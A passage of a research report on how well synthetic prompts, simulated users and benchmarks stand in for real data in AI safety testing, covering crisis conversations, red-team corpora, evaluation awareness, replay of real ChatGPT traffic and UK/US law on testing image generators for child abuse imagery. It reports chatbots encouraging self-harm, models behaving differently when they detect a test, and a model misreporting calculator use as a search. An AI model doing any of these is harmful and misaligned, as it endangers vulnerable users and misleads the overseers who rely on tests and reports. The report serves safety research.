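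The researchers describe HOPE as an imperfect reference. It consists of publicly available transcripts of varying quality and is not a representative sample. It also records people talking to counsellors, and they may say different things to a chatbot. HOPE has no client profiles, so nobody can check whether GPT-5.4 inferred the clients' attributes correctly. A match with HOPE therefore shows similarity to only one collection, and some differences from HOPE may be due to peculiarities of that collection.

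### Planning more varied conversations

Generated conversations may be uniform because a model that writes freely keeps repeating the most typical pattern. In *Beyond Mode Collapse*, Asthana, Ion and Collins Thompson (2026) try to prevent this by planning a conversation separately from writing it. A small planning model first chooses a sequence of moves, such as a question, a reflection of the person's feelings, or a suggestion. A language model then writes a line for each move.

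The planner is a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which learns to produce each plan with a probability proportional to its score. Plans that resemble real conversations score higher. If three plans score 6, 3 and 1, the planner would use them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximizes the score, so it would tend to use the first plan nearly every time.

Asthana and colleagues tested the method on maths tutoring and on ESConv, a collection of 1,300 emotional support conversations. They described every conversation by a list of features, 30 of them for ESConv, such as message length, the share of questions and when the first suggestion comes. They then trained a classifier to tell generated conversations from real ones, and measured how well the generated set covered the variety of the real set. These are the ESConv results when Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the lines:

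| | Real conversations held back | Model writes freely | Model follows a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How easily a classifier tells them from real ones, all features (0–100) | 4.6 | 94.0 | 88.6 |
| The same, ignoring message length and number of messages | 3.2 | 82.7 | 51.3 |
| Resemblance to real conversations (0–1) | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Coverage of the real variety (0–1) | 0.96 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
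| Unlike any real conversation | 5.0% | 1.3% | 24.9% |
| Near-copies | 7.2% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

Planning made the order of moves more lifelike and helped the conversations cover slightly more of the real variety, but it also made a quarter of them outliers, unlike any real conversation. When GPT-5.6 Terra wrote the lines, coverage rose from 0.06 to 0.22, but the share of outliers rose from 12% to 41%. An outlier could be a plausible crisis missing from the real collection or something no person would say. Telling these apart would require a clinician to read the conversations, because the scores don't separate them.

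The near-copy check also compares lists of features rather than words. It counts a generated conversation as a near-copy if its features are unusually close to those of a real conversation in the training data. The check classed 7.2% of the real conversations held back from training as near-copies, though nobody had copied them. A generated conversation could also pass the check while retelling one person's story, if it used more questions and shorter messages. Asthana and colleagues say the check does not formally guarantee privacy and recommend adding differential privacy where such a guarantee is necessary.

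The only test of usefulness for training used tutoring conversations, where classifiers had to tell whether a student's confusion had been resolved. They reached an F1 of 0.79 after training on real conversations, compared with 0.65 on planned synthetic ones and 0.50 on freely written synthetic ones, both written by GPT-5.6 Terra. Tutoring was also the easier case, because planning improved both resemblance and coverage. Asthana and colleagues warn that a synthetic conversation can score as realistic without being clinically appropriate.

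### Chat logs from people who were harmed

A few researchers have obtained real conversations by asking the people harmed in them. Moore and colleagues advertised a survey and worked with the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people emotionally harmed by AI. Users or their relatives supplied 19 usable sets of logs, including those of one user who died by suicide. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, most of them with GPT-4o. All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking. Many believed they had made a scientific discovery or that the chatbot was conscious.

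There were too many messages to annotate by hand, so a Gemini model checked them for 28 kinds of behaviour, such as a chatbot claiming to have feelings. On a sample, its labels agreed with the human majority 77.9% of the time. Two researchers read all 81 messages the model had flagged as suicidal and confirmed 69. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%.

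The 69 messages are about one in 5,700 of the total. There may be more, because the researchers set a high threshold to avoid false alarms and, they warn, people use many euphemisms for suicide. They also revised the instructions several times because the model kept confusing role-play with sincere statements. The users are not a typical sample, since they or their relatives all came forward because something had gone wrong.

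*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tests newer models on 589 excerpts from these logs, drawn from 18 users. A model receives the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and writes the next reply. When it is tested on the user's following message, the conversation it receives contains the original chatbot's reply instead of its own. The test can therefore measure single replies at realistic moments, but not whether a better model would have changed the course of the conversation.

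*Psychosis-bench*, from *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), tests for the same harm with invented conversations. Each of its 16 cases has 12 turns, split into four equal phases that move towards a delusion and a related harm such as financial ruin or isolation. Other models score how far the tested model confirms the delusion, enables the harm and offers help. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) stays closer to real events, using 18 reported cases of harm as templates for 2,160 scenarios.

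| | Where the conversations come from | Length |
|---|---|---|
| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals* | Logs of 19 users | Up to tens of thousands of messages per user |
| *DelusionEval* | Excerpts from 18 users' logs | Up to 20 messages |
| *Psychosis-bench* | 16 invented cases | 12 turns |
| *Simulating Psychological Risks* | Scenarios modelled on 18 reported cases | About 18 exchanges on average |

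Anyone can download *Psychosis-bench*, run it on a new model the same day, and test every model on the same cases. But its conversations always stop after 12 turns, so it can't detect links between what is said and how long a conversation lasts. In the real logs, a message expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted that the rest of the conversation would be more than twice as long. Romantic talk may have kept people chatting, or people already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to turn romantic.

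### What a smoother test would hide

The best evidence concerns long conversation histories. In *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, failed to discourage self-harm in 30.0% of the relevant replies. When Moore and colleagues included 350 earlier messages from the same conversation before the excerpt, the failure rate rose to 41.1%. The excerpts for this measure came from only six users, and the two rates cover partly different conversations because not every excerpt had 350 messages before it. In a separate analysis that accounted for the chatbot's earlier behavior, each extra 100 messages lowered the rate of discouraging harm, to oneself or others, by about four percentage points. A 12-turn test would probably make GPT-5.4 look safer than it is for people who have been talking to it for weeks.

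Real records can also lose their history when someone edits them for release. Moore and colleagues limited the excerpts to 20 messages partly because they could not reliably de-identify longer ones, and they do not release the longer versions. They also preferred excerpts that made sense without the earlier conversation, so the published test contains few messages whose meaning depends on something said a month before. Software sometimes replaced a first name with a surrogate that included a full name and professional title, which looks odd in a casual chat and could help a model detect that it is being tested.

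People may disclose suicide risk only indirectly. Someone who writes "my sister's agreed to take the dog" may be planning a holiday or a suicide. Benchmark makers can include such hints, and *Psychosis-bench* has implicit as well as explicit scenarios, but they can include only the hints they think of. The evidence on how well synthetic data represents indirect disclosure is less direct. In the HOPE comparison, a model could infer the severity of someone's depression about three times as often from synthetic conversations as from real ones. Synthetic patients would probably also be easier for a suicide-risk classifier to assess, which would inflate its score, but the study did not test one.

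Synthetic speakers' moods shift less than those of real speakers, but none of these studies measured whether models reply worse when a real person's mood changes abruptly. In the closest experiment, which was artificial, BN, Sherrill and colleagues added an opening remark, such as one about thoughts of self-harm, to 29 harmless cognitive behavioural therapy exercises on topics like housework or sleep. GPT-OSS-20B, a small model, then left more of the exercises unfinished, and its completion score fell from 92% to 71%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 nearly always finished, but judges flagged a safety check or similar addition in 31% of its replies, which lowered its score.

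It is debatable whether that addition is a fault, since many counsellors would want to ask a client about a remark like that before going back to the housework. The experiment can't settle this because no real client made the remark. Nothing earlier in the conversation leads up to it, and there is no client whose later responses could show whether the question helped.

None of the studies measured self-contradiction. People in crisis may deny something they said two hours earlier, or describe a plan and then call it a joke. The Gemini model's trouble with role-play suggests that real users are often hard to read in this way. Gong and colleagues found that synthetic patients' turns depended too little on what the counsellor had just said, so any reversals may not be responses to anything the counsellor said. The small samples of real transcripts that BN and colleagues propose could show how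 often people contradict themselves, but a 20-message excerpt would catch only contradictions that occur close together.

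## Red-team prompts and simulated users in safety tests

As with invented patients in tests for crisis care, it is unclear how closely invented prompts in tests for misuse resemble what people really type. The prompts in a red-team corpus can come from recorded misuse, people asked to write attacks, or a model, and each source produces a different mix.

### Where the prompts come from

Recorded misuse shows what people asked a chatbot for and how they phrased it. *ToxicChat* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an early collection of real queries to an open-source chatbot. Detectors trained on older toxicity datasets, which came mostly from social media, had clear shortcomings on these queries. One likely reason is that a user can politely ask a chatbot to write an insult, whereas an abusive post contains the insult itself.

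WildChat supplied real conversations in much larger numbers. The first million date from April 2023 to May 2024, when its makers offered free access to ChatGPT models to people who agreed to the release of their transcripts. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) drew about 100,000 of these conversations at random for *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* In about two-thirds, the user wrote only one or two messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. People who know that others will read a transcript probably keep their most sensitive requests out of it, so even a collection of real conversations can have an unrepresentative mix of requests.

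*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) collected tactics that people used in real chats to get around a model's refusals, and used them to build a training and test set called WildJailbreak. According to *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026), two models rewrote plainly harmful requests using two to seven of these tactics, chosen at random. In a sample of 2,000, the rewritten requests averaged 142 tokens, compared with 18 for the direct requests in HarmBench, a widely used test set. Because the tactics come from real chats, WildJailbreak includes some that researchers might not have thought of, but choosing them at random doesn't preserve how often people use each one. The set also includes 78,710 harmless prompts that look like attacks, so that developers can check whether a classifier is reacting to the tactic or to the harm.

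Hired testers and researchers who write attacks usually start from a list of forbidden topics. For HarmBench, researchers had GPT-4 condense AI companies' usage policies into guidelines and then wrote 400 requests by hand. They left out "dual-intent" requests, which could have an innocent purpose. This makes scoring easier, because a model should refuse every remaining request, but it also removes the requests a careful misuser would use to hide their intent. For example, a worried parent or a stalker might ask how to see where someone's phone is. *Intent Laundering* (2026) argues that popular safety datasets are full of openly criminal wording that even unskilled bad actors rarely use.

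A model can write thousands of prompts in a day, but they reflect the model's assumptions about misusers. A model trained to refuse may also write attacks milder than real ones, as happened in the experiments on generated abuse.

### Failure rates on human-written and generated prompts

The source of the prompts can change a model's measured failure rate severalfold. In *NodeSyn*, Rashid, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four unnamed models on queries about medical advice and self-harm. Some queries came from published datasets written by people, some from a model given only the topic, and others from NodeSyn, a method developed at Google.

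NodeSyn first breaks a topic into three levels of subtopics, using a model fine-tuned on 2,576 examples written by experts. It then searches for published reports about each subtopic, notes which countries and social groups they mention, and writes queries that combine these details. The table gives the share of replies that failed. A reply about medical advice failed if it answered without a warning or disclosure, and a reply about self-harm failed if it was harmful or risky.

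| | Human-written queries | Generic synthetic queries | NodeSyn queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice, model A | 20.3% | 9.0% | 26.7% |
| Medical advice, model B | 31.8% | 5.1% | 32.3% |
| Medical advice, model C | 17.5% | 6.9% | 31.3% |
| Medical advice, model D | 24.9% | 5.1% | 28.8% |
| Self-harm, model A | 15.9% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Self-harm, model B | 8.9% | 2.0% | 15.9% |
| Self-harm, model C | 1.9% | 2.3% | 9.9% |
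| Self-harm, model D | 4.8% | 2.0% | 14.6% |

On medical advice, the generic queries made every model look much safer than the human-written ones did and nearly reversed the ranking. Model B failed most often on the human-written queries but tied for the fewest failures on the generic ones, and Kendall's τ between the two rankings is −0.5. Between the NodeSyn and human-written rankings, τ is 0.33 on medical advice, and the two rankings are the same on self-harm. Four models are too few for a precise comparison, but a developer who relied on the generic medical queries could have released the model that failed most often on the human-written ones.

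Rashid and colleagues suggest that the generic queries caused failures less often because they were more explicit. NodeSyn's higher failure rates show that its queries are good at finding faults, but not that they resemble real traffic, since none of the three sets is a random sample of what users ask. The same caution applies to their results for safety classifiers. One classifier passed 13.7% of the human-written queries as safe and 56.4% of NodeSyn's. It may have been right to pass some of NodeSyn's, because some were written from the point of view of researchers and healthcare workers.

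Safety classifiers can also do well on prompts because the prompts are public. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared results on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks with results on 145 new ones. One classifier scored 64.8% on the public prompts and 24.1% on the new ones. Its makers may have trained it on some of the public prompts. But the public prompts were also openly harmful, while the new ones put harmful requests in an innocent-looking context. The comparison can't separate these explanations, and the researchers had made up the new prompts too.

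### Correcting the mix

A developer who knows how real misuse divides into categories can correct for some of these differences. Suppose that 90% of a synthetic test consists of direct requests, which state the harmful aim openly, and 10% of indirect ones, which disguise it. In real misuse, 40% of requests are direct and 60% are indirect. The model fails on 1% of direct requests and 12% of indirect ones, so

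failure rate in the test = 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 12% = 2.1%

failure rate in real misuse = 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 12% = 7.6%

As with the plain and oblique stalking reports, the error comes entirely from the mix of direct and indirect prompts. The developer corrects the estimate by weighting each category's failure rate by its share of real misuse instead of its share of the test. This is the same as counting each direct prompt 0.4/0.9 ≈ 0.44 times and each indirect prompt 0.6/0.1 = 6 times.

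Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In a test of 1,000 prompts, only 100 are indirect, so the 95% interval around 7.6% is about ±3.8 percentage points. With synthetic data, the developer can narrow the interval by generating more indirect prompts. A test with 600 indirect and 400 direct prompts reduces it to about ±1.6 points.

Finding out the real mix is harder. A company can estimate it from aggregate statistics on its users' chats, but it can count only the misuse it detects. Suppose its filter catches 90% of direct misuse and 30% of indirect misuse. If 40 of every 100 attempts are direct and 60 are indirect, it records 36 direct and 18 indirect, so indirect requests appear to make up a third of misuse instead of 60%. Reweighting with those shares gives a failure rate of 4.7%, which is closer to the true rate than 2.1% but still far too low.

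Reweighting cannot correct for a category that is missing from the test, because the correction would have to divide by zero. Suppose that 5% of real misuse unfolds over many conversations and the test has no such cases. The other categories contribute 0.95 × 7.6% = 7.2% to the overall rate. The missing one could add between 0 and 5 points, depending on how often the model fails on it, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 7.2% to 12.2%. A developer who knows that the category exists can at least calculate this range, but one who doesn't will report 7.6%, and nothing in the test results will show that a category is missing.

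### Simulated users

Single prompts can't test how a model behaves as a conversation develops, so many developers have a second model play the user. The best comparisons of these simulated users with people come from customer service. τ-bench, a popular benchmark, gives an AI agent tasks such as changing a flight, with a model as the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in its 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout.

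The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with human users. It completed more with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. The simulators made the tasks easier because their messages gave everything the agent needed at the start and stayed calm when it made mistakes. For example, 49.0% of GPT-4o's messages were polite and 1.0% were short, compared with 15.3% and 29.0% of people's messages. On an overall index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0 out of 100, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

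Making simulators more realistic is difficult. Models fine-tuned to imitate users gave lower success rates than humans did, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following task instructions, not to realism. In a small trial on 50 tasks, the researchers wrote a new prompt for one simulator using what they had learned about people. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

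Simulated users can also produce a fairly accurate average even when individual results are wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 τ-bench tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how often an agent succeeded with a simulated user. The agent's average success rate was 50% with the simulator, by design, and 45.2% with people in the United States. But with those people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had always failed with the simulator, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where its simulated success rate was 60%.

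Luck explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. The researchers identified these tasks by the agent failing five times in a row, and an agent with a true success rate of 20% still has a 33% chance of doing that. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the overestimate on the moderate tasks.

The simulator also represented some people better than others. Its predictions were typically off by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English, a dialect many Black Americans speak. Agents succeeded 50.6% of the time with the first group and 39.4% with the second. Success also varied with the choice of simulator, ranging from 67.0% to 75.9% across four simulators with one agent and all 115 retail tasks.

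The participants in both studies were acting from instructions that described what their customer wanted. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, studied people pursuing their own goals. They took 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing, extracted each user's goal and gave it to 24 simulators. A model then described the user's behavior in each conversation, such as how fully they specified a request, and software sorted the descriptions into 500 groups.

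The researchers measured how differently real and simulated users were spread across these groups, where 0 means no difference. Two sets of real users with similar goals differed by 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. The closest simulator differed from real users by 0.246 on coding and 0.411 on writing, and the one closest on writing had been trained on WildChat itself. Larger models weren't reliably closer to people. Mixing simulators with complementary habits narrowed the gap. Comparing the raw text of the conversations made every simulator look close to real users, so similar wording is weak evidence of similar behaviour.

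None of these experiments involved misuse, and it is hard to predict whether simulated attackers would be weaker or stronger than real ones. A simulator that stays polite might give up its attack too easily. But GPT-4o changed its approach in 19.1% of its messages, compared with 8.4% for people, which could make it a more resourceful attacker than most real ones.

### Prompts that look like a test

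Artificial prompts can also distort results because a model may recognise them as a test. The ability to tell a test from real use is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, its measured failure rate will be lower than its rate in real use, even for the categories the test covers.

In 2025, Needham and colleagues showed nine leading models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents using tools. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer tests and 12 models, which scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest model from each of three companies scored higher than its predecessors.

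These scores depend partly on how researchers measure awareness. Using one fixed set of questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Which model wrote the replies in a transcript also accounted for 11% of the variation in ratings. All the judges rated transcripts by Claude models as more like real use than those by GPT or Gemini models, so a judge can appear to recognise a test when it is only responding to the writing model's style.

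A model that can recognize a test when asked may not notice one, or take it into account, when it isn't asked. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), examined OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in both situations. One copy of the model judged whether finished conversations were tests. Separate monitors checked the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had produced during the conversations for any thought about oversight, or for an explicit statement that it was in an alignment test.

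| | Judged to be a test | Reasoned about oversight | Stated that it was an alignment test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.12% | 0.018% |
| Real conversations with a regenerated reply | 5.1% | 0.08% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.9% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.0% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 29.1% | 0% |
| AIME, a maths exam | 99.9% | 1.5% | 0% |

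The judge identified almost every conventional test as a test, often from obvious cues such as exam formatting. But GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about oversight during the maths exam, so a recognisable test doesn't always prompt such reasoning. GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight most often in the alignment tests, where a change in behaviour would distort the results most.

Some evidence suggests that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested. According to OpenAI, this awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues review experiments that altered the internal signals associated with awareness in models and found that safety-related behaviour shifted. Safety training can add to the problem. The speaker in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that some alignment training of OpenAI's o3 at least doubled its evaluation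 awareness.

Reweighting can't correct for this. In the earlier example, suppose the model recognises 80% of the indirect prompts as a test and fails on 2% of those, but still fails on 12% of the rest. Its measured failure rate on indirect prompts is 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 12% = 4.0%. Even with the correct mix of prompts, the estimated overall rate is 0.4 × 1% + 0.6 × 4.0% = 2.8%, while the real rate is 7.6%.

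### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI addresses this by building the test from real usage. Its researchers take a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and have the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model labels the replies, and the share with a given fault is used to forecast how often that fault will occur after release. A random sample needs no reweighting because it has roughly the real mix of requests. GPT-5.2 also rated these conversations no more test-like than real traffic, as shown in the table above.

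Williams and colleagues tried this on four releases of GPT-5 models, using about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They compared it with OpenAI's usual test prompts, which come from real conversations in which an earlier model had misbehaved. For faults whose frequency changed by at least half between releases, replaying a random sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the usual prompts. Both methods start from real records, so the difference illustrates how much selection matters.

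The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. Half were within a factor of 1.5 of the rate after release, but for GPT-5.4 they were no more accurate overall than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors arose because the replay didn't accurately reproduce the software around the model. Still, an automated search of the replayed conversations would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model that introduced it, whereas a list of forbidden topics would be unlikely to include such a fault.

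To protect users, the researchers included only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and excluded temporary chats and business accounts. Software removed account identifiers and other identifying details before any testing, and OpenAI published only overall rates and comparisons. Automatic removal often leaves enough detail to identify someone, so users' main protection is that the conversations stay inside the company.

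Keeping the records private also means that nobody outside the company can repeat the test, so Williams and colleagues tried WildChat as a public substitute. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's own recent data. Sheahan and Carroll found that WildChat's errors were about 37 times as large for six faults connected with tool use and longer tasks as for the other faults. Few people were using chatbots for such work when WildChat's first million conversations took place.

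Replaying conversations also misses rare failures. If a model does something catastrophic once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including a case, and a 95% chance would require about 30 million. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit of its experiments at about one case in 200,000 messages. Sampling more heavily from risky conversations and then correcting for the skew could lower that limit, but this is reweighting again, and it works only if somebody has already had a conversation of the relevant kind.

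### Testing for harms that nobody has recorded

Advocates of synthetic tests base their case on this gap. A company can't replay misuse of a feature it hasn't released, and some dangers are so severe that even one real case would be unacceptable. OpenAI presents replay as a supplement to red-teaming and targeted tests, which it still considers necessary for rare and severe harms.

Researchers can also publish invented prompts, so that others can run the same test on any model. The results may be informative even though the prompts are artificial. Sheahan and Carroll had GPT-5.4 judge models' replies to 10,000 WildChat prompts and compared the resulting ranking with one from Petri, an auditing tool that generates all its conversations. Of the 55 possible pairs among the eleven models in both rankings, 53 were in the same order. However, Petri tests for serious failures, such as deceiving users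 or resisting oversight, which are rare in WildChat. Both rankings may therefore reflect a general tendency to make ordinary mistakes, in which case their agreement is little evidence about serious failures.

A third advantage is that someone who writes both the request and the simulated user can change one detail at a time, such as the user's job. In real records, such details tend to vary together. NodeSyn labels every query with its subtopic, country and social group. Rashid and colleagues used these labels to trace most of the unsafe medical answers to questions about malpractice liability and emergency procedures.

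Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, used this control to test detectors of harmful comments. They gave a model a real Reddit discussion and a two-part persona, which combined an invented user's background, interests and favourite forums with a strategy for causing trouble, such as using a sensitive subject to shock people. The model then wrote a comment in that character. By switching each part on and off, the researchers showed that either one made the comments more varied. With both, the vocabulary of GPT-4o's comments grew from 4,707 words to 6,902.

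To check that the comments were harmful, five people read 100 of them, half written by personas told to troll and half by personas told to be helpful. On average the readers classified 88.8% correctly, and the majority verdict was right for 96%. Their agreement was substantial (a kappa of 0.70, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Four detectors did much worse, flagging an average of 13.5% of the trolling comments, compared with 24.2% and 28.7% on two existing collections of trolling.

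The human check shows that most of the trolling comments were harmful, but not that they resemble what trolls write. The check was also fairly easy, since the harmless comments came from personas trying to be nice and not from ordinary Reddit users, who can be blunt or sarcastic without trolling. Detection rates may be low partly because the comments were mild. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that models with safety training may avoid open aggression, and that a fixed list of strategies can miss new ones. Their benchmark shows that detectors miss some kinds of trolling, but it can't measure how much real trolling they miss.

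Synthetic tests can also help developers obtain the real records they lack. *CG-Probes* (2026) describes a safety filter for patients' search queries at a Czech cancer centre. Urgent queries were so rare in the search logs that about 65% of the test queries in one high-risk class and 97% in another were synthetic. The researchers are least certain how the filter would perform on real queries in these classes. But they point out that a reliable enough filter, once in use, would let the centre safely collect more real high-risk queries to replace the synthetic ones in later tests.

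## Child sexual abuse imagery, where the stand-in is also illegal

A developer who can't use real chats or crisis conversations can still write, act out or generate replacements. This is mostly impossible with child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because in many countries it is also a crime to make or keep realistic synthetic images. A company that wants to know whether its image generator can produce such images may have neither real examples nor a lawful way to make artificial ones.

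*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that trying to generate CSAM is unlawful in several jurisdictions, including the United States, whatever the tester's intent and even if the attempt fails. Developers therefore can't prompt a model and count its failures, as they would for other harms.

The need for such tests is growing. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which collects reports of CSAM in the US, received 4,700 reports of AI-generated material in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024. WebWire's *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content*, a 2026 press release, puts the 2025 figure at more than 1.5 million. The number of reports also depends on how hard companies look, so the amount of material may not have grown as fast.

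### The law in the UK and the US

UK law treats real and synthetic images much alike. Its main offences cover "pseudo-photographs", which look like photographs but needn't show a real event, and a separate offence covers other images, such as drawings. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* adds two offences, neither of which was in force in August 2026. One covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool designed to create such images, and carries a sentence of up to five years.

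The other offence covers realistic pornographic images in which someone is under 16 or pretending to be. Actors can stand in for counselling clients, but this offence would restrict using adult actors to replace CSAM. It allows a defence for people who have a legitimate reason to possess an image.

In 1969 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Stanley v. Georgia* that freedom of speech prevents a state from punishing someone merely for having obscene material at home. Its rulings in 1982 and 1990 allowed states to ban sexual images of real children, even when kept at home, because making them involves abusing a child and circulating them harms that child again. In 2002, in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition*, the Court struck down a ban on computer-generated images that showed no real child and were not necessarily obscene. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower ban on obscene images of minors,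 whether or not the minors are real.

The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied these precedents to AI in *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026). Prosecutors had accused Anderegg of making obscene images with Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can run on their own computer, and of sending some to a minor. On 25 August the court ruled that they could not charge him with possessing such images in his own home, because they showed no real child.

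The government had argued that synthetic images help abusers groom children, normalise abuse, sustain the market for real images and make real victims harder to find. The court replied that the Supreme Court had rejected all four arguments in 2002, and that a lower court had to follow that decision. The judges admitted to "some misgivings", and two of the three asked the Supreme Court for further guidance.

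The ruling leaves most of the law in place. The charges of producing the images, distributing them and sending them to a minor still stand, and images of real children remain unprotected. Prosecutors also continue to win production cases. The US Department of Justice (2026) reported that a jury convicted a Springfield man of receiving CSAM and using AI to produce obscene images, after a trial that began in June.

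| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Making or sharing a realistic AI image of no real child | Illegal | Illegal if obscene |
| Keeping that image at home | Illegal | Protected in the Seventh Circuit (Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin) |
| Keeping an image of a real child at home | Illegal | Illegal |

Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, notes that the constitutional rules behind the decision have no real counterpart in Britain. Even in the US, the decision does little for developers, because it applies to the home, not an office, and doesn't protect producing images, which testing a generator requires. The government had also conceded that the images in this case showed no actual child. A company whose model learned from millions of photographs would struggle to be sure of that for every output.

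### The UK testing defence

The UK has created a way to permit some tests. On 12 November 2025, the UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) announced a legal defence for authorised testers. *Crime and Policing Bill* (Hanson, 2025), a letter from the Home Office minister responsible for the bill in the House of Lords, explained that developers were legally blocked from testing for CSAM or faced significant legal risk if they tried. An earlier draft of the bill would have let ministers authorise tests for CSAM. The new clauses extended this to other kinds of output, such as advice on grooming, and to extreme pornography and intimate images made or shared without consent.

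Under the Act as passed, a tester gains protection in four steps:

1. **Ministers write regulations that create the defence.** Hanson told the Lords, in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*, that these would go through the affirmative procedure, which means that Parliament has to approve them.
2. **The Secretary of State authorises particular testers.** The Act doesn't restrict who can apply. The government has mentioned AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), which finds CSAM online and works to have it removed.
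3. **The tester investigates a technology.** The purpose must be to find out whether someone made or adapted it to create prohibited material, or whether it can be used to do so.
4. **The tester follows any conditions.** Ministers can change or withdraw an authorisation, charge fees and make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break a condition. The government also promised a group of experts to help design safeguards against leaks and protect researchers' wellbeing.

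The defence can apply to offences under twelve legal provisions in England and Wales, and to similar offences in Scotland and Northern Ireland. These offences include making and possessing indecent images of children, possessing a tool for generating them, and possessing a manual on how to abuse children. The new offence involving people who pretend to be under 16 is not on the list, though ministers can add it.

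The power to make regulations came into force on 29 June 2026. Ministers do not appear to have used it by early December, so testers probably still have no defence. The power also covers only the testing of technology that might create prohibited material, so it would probably not allow a company to collect such material to train a classifier that detects it.

The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners thought the plan too weak. Briefly's summary of the story, *UK seeks to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing*, quotes a demand for "a mandatory duty for AI developers to use this provision". The Act contains no such duty. Neither the government's announcement nor Hanson's speech introducing the clauses explained why testing should be voluntary. Hanson argued that the law was holding back organisations that wanted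 to test. That is a good reason to permit testing, but it doesn't address companies that would rather not know the result.

A duty to test would also have drawbacks. More organisations would have to produce illegal images and keep them from leaking, and more staff would have to look at them. It would do little to stop people who deliberately adapt a model to make CSAM, since they would be unlikely to submit it for testing. The new offence of making or possessing an image generator for this purpose is aimed at them.

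### Matching known images

Platforms can detect known CSAM without holding any. An organisation that is allowed to keep an image calculates its hash, a digital fingerprint, and shares only the hash. A platform then hashes the images its users upload and looks for matches. IWF's *Image Intercept* offers this service to small businesses.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, announced stricter rules on 16 November in *Platforms must take stronger action to combat child sexual abuse material online* (2026). The rules extend hash matching to more sites, including pornography services, according to IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery*.

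A hash match is strong evidence that an image is already on the list. But a new image, whether photographed or generated, has no hash on the list to match. Hashes can also show only whether a particular output copies a known image, not whether a model can produce CSAM.

The new rules deal with part of this gap. Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that large platforms will have to detect CSAM that nobody has seen before, though only in content that users share publicly. The rules will take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. Finding new images requires a classifier or something similar, so platforms will need tools trained on images most developers can't lawfully hold, or on some substitute.

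### Training a classifier without holding the images

One solution is custodial training, in which an organisation that is allowed to hold the material trains a classifier on its own computers, using an outside developer's software. Only the trained classifier leaves the organisation. The classifier is trained on real abuse images, and the organisation can measure how many it misses.

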